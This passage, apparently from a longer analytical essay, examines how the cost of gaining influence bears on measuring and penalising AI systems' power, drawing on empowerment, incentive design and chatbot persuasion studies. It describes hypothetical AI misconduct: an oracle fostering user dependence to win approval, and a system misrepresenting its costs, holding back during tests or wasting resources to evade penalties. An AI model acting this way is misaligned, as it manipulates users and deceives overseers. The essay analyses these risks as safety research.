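The oracle incurs a cost when it builds up this reliance. Oberman assumes that the oracle's reward is the user's approval. A message that encourages reliance is slightly less useful, so the oracle immediately loses an amount c of approval. But people who rely on the oracle question it less and approve of it more, so it gains approval later. The loss c is a cost of acquiring power, in the same sense as the cost of raising an army.

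With Oberman's figures, c is 0.1, and the first such message raises ε from 0 to 0.01. That adds 0.01 to the oracle's approval in every later round. If each round's approval counts 0.95 times as much as the previous round's, these gains total 0.19, which is more than c, so the message is worth sending. If the factor is 0.9, they total only 0.09, and the oracle does better to give its most useful answer. Each further message adds less because there is less independence left to erode. With a factor of 0.95, the oracle stops encouraging reliance when ε reaches about 0.47.

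The length of the relationship can matter as much as the cost. Suppose the system loses its memory after every session, which returns ε to 0. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains from an opening message of this kind over the 14 later rounds are worth about 0.097, just less than the cost. In a session of 16 rounds, the gains rise to about 0.102, above the cost, so the oracle starts to encourage reliance.

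If c were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the oracle would not encourage reliance even in an endless relationship with a factor of 0.95. Neither of Oberman's measures of power includes c. An oracle with an ε of 0.3 has the same power whether gaining the person's reliance cost it a great deal or nothing. As with Mill's scruples, we need to know c to predict which systems will become powerful, but not to judge how vulnerable the person is now.

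Refusal has no extra opportunity cost for the person in this model, because following the advice has become a habit and nobody threatens a penalty for breaking it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions and, a year later, can't work out the route alone. Oberman acknowledges that this loss of skill can happen but leaves it out of the calculations. If we include it, strength also rises. Suppose ignoring the assistant once took the driver 2 extra minutes and now takes 20. The opportunity cost of refusing is then ten times as high, though the assistant has promised and threatened nothing.

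The model is deliberately simple, and Oberman gives mathematical results, not observations of real users. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, and who may gain power from that advice. For example, a driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and take another road.

### Degree, scope and the price of surveillance

Philosophers who write about AI and power usually start from one party's power over another, as Dahl did. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) examines automated systems that help decide what people can know, what they can have and what their options are. He proposes judging power by its degree, scope and concentration.

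Degree is how substantial and robust A's effects on B can be. A system that helps decide whether B goes to prison has a higher degree of power than one that selects the advertisements B sees. Scope is the proportion of B's life that A can influence and the range of choices affected, which is close to Dahl's use of the word. Concentration concerns how many people A has power over.

Degree is closer to Harsanyi's strength than anything in empowerment, POWER or AUP, because it reflects how much is at stake for B. But when a court's software recommends a long prison sentence, the degree of power is high because the effect on the defendant is large, while its strength is zero if there was no demand the defendant could have obeyed to avoid the sentence.

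Lazar also points out that a tiny influence over each person can add up. In an evenly divided electorate of 10 million, a system that raised each person's chance of voting for one candidate by 0.002 would bring that candidate about 20,000 extra votes, even though its amount of power over any one voter would be almost too small to notice.

Cost appears in Lazar's account of how AI changes power, although it is not one of his dimensions. He observes that surveillance by people takes a lot of labour and money, while automated surveillance does not. For example, an employer can have software scan all its workers' messages for forbidden behaviour.

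The restaurant owner's threat of 6 shows how much difference this could make. Its average cost was 3.2, including 2 units for checking on the cook and for his resentment. Suppose the checking accounts for 1.5 of those 2 units and software now does it at no cost. The average cost falls to 1.7. The cook faces the same penalty and is as likely to comply as before, so the strength, amount, degree and scope of the owner's power over him have not changed. But an owner with a fixed budget could now threaten nearly twice as many cooks, and the concentration of power would rise.

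## Models that charge for control, and whether an AI power penalty should

The restaurant owner's saving on surveillance would show up only in a model that assigns a cost to influence. Engineers have one such model for control over physical devices, and game theorists and AI researchers have several for influence over people or software agents. Most of these models are about gaining control, not limiting it, but they help in deciding whether a penalty on an AI system's power should take into account what that power costs the system.

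### The price of one more bit

We found the warehouse robot's empowerment by counting rooms, but counting fails when the robot can choose any value on a continuous scale. Suppose it pushes a lever and then reads the lever's position from a sensor with small random errors. If it can push as hard as it likes, it can choose pushes so far apart that the errors never make one look like another, and its empowerment is infinite. Salge and colleagues avoid this by capping the average energy of the actions at P, where the energy of a push is the square of its size.

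If the errors have a variance of 1, the robot's empowerment in bits is

½ log₂(1 + P)

*Probing Capacity* (2010) gives the general version, which replaces P with P/N, where N is the variance of the noise. The sensor readings vary partly because the pushes differ and partly because of the noise. The formula compares the total variance, 1 + P, with the variance from the noise alone. An observer can tell roughly √(1 + P) different pushes apart. To double that number, the robot needs about twice the range of pushes, which takes about four times the energy.

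| Empowerment in bits | Pushes an observer can tell apart | Energy (P) | Extra energy for the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 63 | 48 |

This is a power schedule, although the robot has power over a lever instead of a person. If each bit were worth 6 units of energy to the robot, it would stop soon after the first, because the second takes 12. The energy is a cost of power in Harsanyi's sense only if the robot could have used it for something else, and a robot plugged into the wall gives up almost nothing by using it.

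When several levers share one energy budget, the robot does best to put energy first into the lever that amplifies its pushes most. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) uses this calculation with a limit on the actuators' total power. In the formula, amplification multiplies the energy put into a lever. Suppose the robot can stand next to one lever with an amplification of 3, or between two levers with an amplification of 1 each.

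| Energy (P) | Bits at the single lever | Bits between the two levers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 21 | 3 | 3.52 |

The two schedules cross at an energy of 8, like those of the residents' association and the builder. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations of a motorized pendulum. With a weak motor, the pendulum had high empowerment when upright and little when hanging down. With a stronger motor, hanging down also gave it high empowerment, and a controller designed to increase empowerment left it there. They capped average energy because this makes the mathematics manageable, but they thought hard limits on each movement would suit many robots better.

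A designer can also set a price on control by combining it with a task in one objective. The controller that Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, describe maximises

β × empowerment + task score

If β is 2, the controller will give up 2 points of task score for one more unit of empowerment. On pendulum tasks, a controller using both measures succeeded at least as often as one using either alone. One reason is that the task score counted only time spent upright, so it gave no guidance while the pendulum was hanging down.

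A negative β would turn the same formula into a penalty on control. Chung and colleagues did not try this, but their results suggest that the penalty could worsen the controller's performance by taking away something that helped it do its task.

### Promises that nobody has to pay

People and software agents have preferences, so someone who wants to influence them can offer them money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, ask how much such influence must cost. They consider an outsider who can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and who cannot change the rules of the game, forbid any choice or fine anyone.

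In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, it slows down and each agent gets half as much, 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to choose different providers.

The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses fast and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses slow. Agent 2 does better on the slow provider whatever agent 1 does, getting 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 chooses fast and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 chooses slow. So agent 1 chooses fast, agent 2 chooses slow, and the outsider pays nothing. If each agent would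 otherwise have tossed a coin, the probability of this outcome rises from 0.25 to 1, so the amount of power is 0.75.

The restaurant owner has to pay the bonus when it works, but these promises would cost money only if they failed. They also leave the agents' payoffs unchanged in the outcome that occurs. Agent 2 gets 4 and would get 3 by switching, just as before. The promises work by making each agent sure of what the other will do.

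Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to depart from it, so an outcome is free only when no player could gain this way.

| Outcome the outsider wants | Gain to agent 1 from departing | Gain to agent 2 from departing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on the fast provider, agent 2 on the slow one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
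| Both on the fast provider | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both on the slow provider | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The price is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can then gain by changing strategy alone. An outsider can therefore choose among existing equilibria without paying, but must pay to sustain any other outcome.

Power can still have a cost when the outsider ends up paying nothing. The agents have to believe that the outsider would pay the 10, and the outsider has to be able to see what they chose. The outsider may have spent years building a reputation for paying, and may need to keep money in reserve that could have earned something elsewhere. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that calculating the best offer can become impractical in large games when the outsider would accept any of several outcomes. They also show that when the agents have private information, an outsider generally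 cannot redirect them without paying, though it can in some auctions.

### Steering agents that learn

The agents in that example work out at once which choice is best. Many software agents instead learn by trial and error over many rounds. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that the agents have "no regret", meaning that over time their average payoff comes close to what they would have earned by always making the best single choice. Such agents can settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. A mediator pays them to try to move them to a chosen equilibrium.

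Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee influence over the agents if the game goes on for long enough, because the payment per round becomes too small for the agents to have to respond to it. But a growing budget can be enough even if the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. In simple games with payoffs between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants that depend on the game, the average is about 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 in total, and about 0.01 over 100 million rounds, or a million in total.

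In games with several stages, the mediator may see the agents' moves but not what they would have done in other situations. A fixed cap on each payment then makes steering impossible in some games, however many payments the mediator makes. Steering becomes possible if the cap can rise with the length of the game.

Steering agents away from equilibrium is harder, as it is with one-off promises. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) show in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* that steering players to some combinations of actions in two-player games requires a payment that does not shrink from round to round, and they calculate a minimum for it.

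A mediator may not know what the agents want. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a planner who posts rewards and penalties while learning the agents' private costs from how they respond. The planner's average shortfall relative to someone who knew those costs from the start tends to zero. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, prove that a mediator who sees only how the agents play can learn enough about their preferences to steer them to its preferred equilibrium. Average payments also tend to zero, but slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, they are still about 0.1 after 100 million rounds. The proof also assumes that the agents learn separately in each situation the mediator labels as different, which people may not do.

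### Agents that pay for influence themselves

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent the ability to reward the others and made it bear the cost. An agent learns which rewards to offer by maximising

its own later reward − α × the rewards it gives away

where α sets how much the giving counts. "Later" matters because a reward changes another agent's behaviour only after that agent has learned from it.

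One of Yang and colleagues' test games has two agents in a room. An agent that leaves through the door gets 10 points, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1 point. Ordinary learning agents never solved the game, because neither had a reason to pull the lever. If the first agent gives the second 2 of its points for pulling it, the second ends up with 1 point and the first with 8. In the compliance model, r is 2 and x is 1. The researchers similarly set the maximum reward high enough to outweigh any penalty or opportunity cost of cooperating.

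Their agents came close to the best possible total of 9. The agent at the lever also learned to stop rewarding the agent at the door, because it gave something up to provide those rewards and gained nothing in return. In a harder game, one agent cleaned a river while the other picked the apples that grew as a result and rewarded the cleaner. In both games, agents used influence when they gained more from it than they gave up.

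Charging agents for the rewards they gave did not make their influence good for everyone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate, for a joint payoff close to the best possible −2. When one of them played an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected, and the joint payoff fell to about −3. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from exploiting others with its rewards. They also warn that the cost can drive an agent's rewards to zero before it has learned whether they work.

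### What it costs to persuade a voter

AI systems influence people mostly through conversation, not payments. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this influence costs. They argued that earlier research had measured how persuasive a chatbot is once someone talks to it, but not the cost of getting a voter to talk to it.

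In their first experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or chatted with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later, with no detectable difference between them. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no difference. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, three issues and a newer model, compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements, and on the finer of two scales it did slightly worse.

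Chen and colleagues then paid to recruit people for conversations, through advertisements on Meta's platforms and through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. They divided the cost of each conversation by the five-week effect. For ordinary campaigning, they used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed rise in support | Cost per person persuaded |
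|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | 5 cents | 0.05 points | 100 dollars |
| Chatbot, recruited by Meta advertisement | 3.68 dollars | 5 points | 74 dollars |
| Chatbot, same method plus a 1-dollar reward | 2.64 dollars | 5 points | 53 dollars |
| Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | 2.39 dollars | 5 points | 48 dollars |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1 per cent of the video advertisement's effect would survive in a real campaign, where people, unlike those in the experiment, do not have to watch it. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14 per cent. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all, which they acknowledge could overstate it. At 14 per cent, the advertisement would cost only about 7 dollars per person persuaded. The two methods would cost about the same at roughly 2 per cent.

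The cost per person persuaded also depends on the price of advertising. Campaign professionals reported a price of five cents a view from the 2024 election. Google's own figures were between 0.27 and 0.81 cents, which would lower the cost per person persuaded to between 5 and 16 dollars, even with the harshest discount.

Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not yet a much greater threat than existing methods, partly because it is hard to recruit enough people. Persuading every American on Prolific at the estimated rate would win only about 5,500 supporters. They measured support for policies, not votes, and tested one short conversation per person.

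The cost estimate has changed little since. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the study has appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with a range of 48 to 75 dollars. The effect may be larger than Chen and colleagues found. In a separate study in *Nature*, chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election and moved preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. The study had 2,306 participants in the United States, according to Nature Asia. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was "substantially bigger" than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Rand was comparing the chatbots with what advertisements usually achieve, whereas Chen and colleagues tested the two side by side.

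*Tailored Truths* (2025), another study of persuasion by language models, predicts that more efficient computing will make such persuasion even cheaper. But in Chen and colleagues' figures, computing accounts for only about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation, so free computing would lower the 74 dollars only to 73.

Recruitment is the main expense, and its size depends on who wants the influence. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company persuading its own chatbot's users would have almost no recruitment cost. At 5 cents a conversation and an effect of 5 points, it would spend about 1 dollar per person persuaded.

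### Predicting whether a system will use its influence

Suppose an AI system that handles a company's purchases can ask its manager for a larger budget. Preparing a persuasive case would raise the chance that she agrees by 0.5. The larger budget is worth v to the system's task, and v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The system makes the attempt when 0.5v is greater than the cost of the attempt. Its designers can raise that cost by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each attempt.

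| System's own cost | Penalty | Total cost | How often it tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | Never |

The amount of power is 0.5 in every row, but without a penalty the system tries four times as often when its own cost is 1 as when it is 4. Predictions of what the system will do should therefore include the cost. Published models support this. The agents that Yang and colleagues trained stopped giving rewards that didn't benefit them, and Oberman's oracle encouraged reliance only when the cost in approval was low enough.

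Neither paper proposes a penalty, so the step from prediction to penalty is an inference. If the designers want attempts to be rare but not impossible, they need a penalty of 3 when an attempt costs the system 1, and none when it costs 4. A flat penalty of 3 would stop attempts that already cost the system 4, even when the manager would have been glad to hear the case. Yang and colleagues' warning about costs that drive rewards to zero too early points to the same danger.

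But a penalty that allows for cost works only while the cost estimate is right. Suppose the designers set no penalty because the system needs 4 units of effort to prepare its case, and an upgrade later reduces this to 1. The system will then try 80 per cent of the time instead of 20. There is reason to expect such changes. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator learns what the players want as it goes along, and a system that already knows what its manager wants no longer has to find out. Chen and colleagues, writing about persuasion, similarly call for repeated assessment as models improve.

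The system may also have a reason to mislead its designers, since if a high cost earns a lower penalty, it gains by appearing to find persuasion difficult. Schelling observed that bargainers misrepresent their limits, and planners who set incentives often cannot see private costs. Applying this to AI systems is an inference, but in the example, a system with a true cost of 1 avoids the penalty if it passes for one with a cost of 4. Designers could estimate the cost from the system's behaviour instead, though a system that expected this could hold back during the test. It could also waste resources to make its influence look costly, as the warehouse robot could lower its AUP penalty by wasting charge.

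A price that works for routine purchases may do little when the system has a great deal to gain. If v could be anything up to 100, for example, a total cost of 4 would deter the system only 8 per cent of the time.

A system's own cost also depends on who pays. If preparing the case costs 4 units but the company's money covers 3, the system's own cost is only 1. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues made giving rewards costly to an agent by subtracting the cost from its objective. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chatbot bore none of the cost. When people bear the cost of a system's influence, that may be a reason for a larger penalty, but the cost won't deter the system unless its objective includes it.

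### Limiting what a system could do

A limit on capability, by contrast, is meant to hold even if the designers have misjudged the system's goals, so it should not depend on whether the system would find its influence worth the cost. Like Mill's legal power over his wife, a system's ability to take control of a power station exists even if using it would be very costly.

We cannot ignore cost completely, though. Salge and colleagues had to cap the energy of actions because empowerment would otherwise be infinite, and Monderer and Tennenholtz note that an outsider who can pay enough can bring about any outcome. A safety limit therefore needs a budget. The designers can ask how much influence the system could have if it used everything it could plausibly obtain, and they should not subtract the expense of using those resources. They should also test several budgets because, as in the pendulum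 example, the safer of two designs at a low budget may be the more dangerous one at a higher budget.

A budget can also restrict the system directly, if people outside the system enforce it. A robot whose motor cannot use more than 3 units of energy gets at most one bit from its lever, however much it would value a second bit. Zhang and colleagues' proof is encouraging for the same reason, because it shows that a system with a fixed total budget cannot steer learning agents indefinitely by payments alone.

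However, money is only one means of influence. The outsider in the service-provider example redirected two agents without spending anything, so a cap on payments would not have prevented this. The designers would also have to limit what the system can credibly promise. Neither cap would limit its influence through persuasion.

### Comparing two systems

Someone choosing between two AI systems needs to know how much influence each could have at the same cost, which means comparing their power schedules.

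Such a comparison can easily go wrong. In Chen and colleagues' estimates, another reasonable discount for the advertisements reverses the ranking. A fair comparison of two AI systems requires the same test, the same allowance for the difference between a test and real use, and the same rule about whose costs count. A single cost per person persuaded also doesn't show how many people each system could reach at that price.

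The systems also have to be in the same position. An evaluator might find that one chatbot costs 48 dollars per person persuaded and another costs 1 dollar, only because the second already has users. That difference matters to an election official, who is concerned with the influence each company could have now. A company choosing a model for its own product should exclude the difference from its comparison, because either model would reach the same users.
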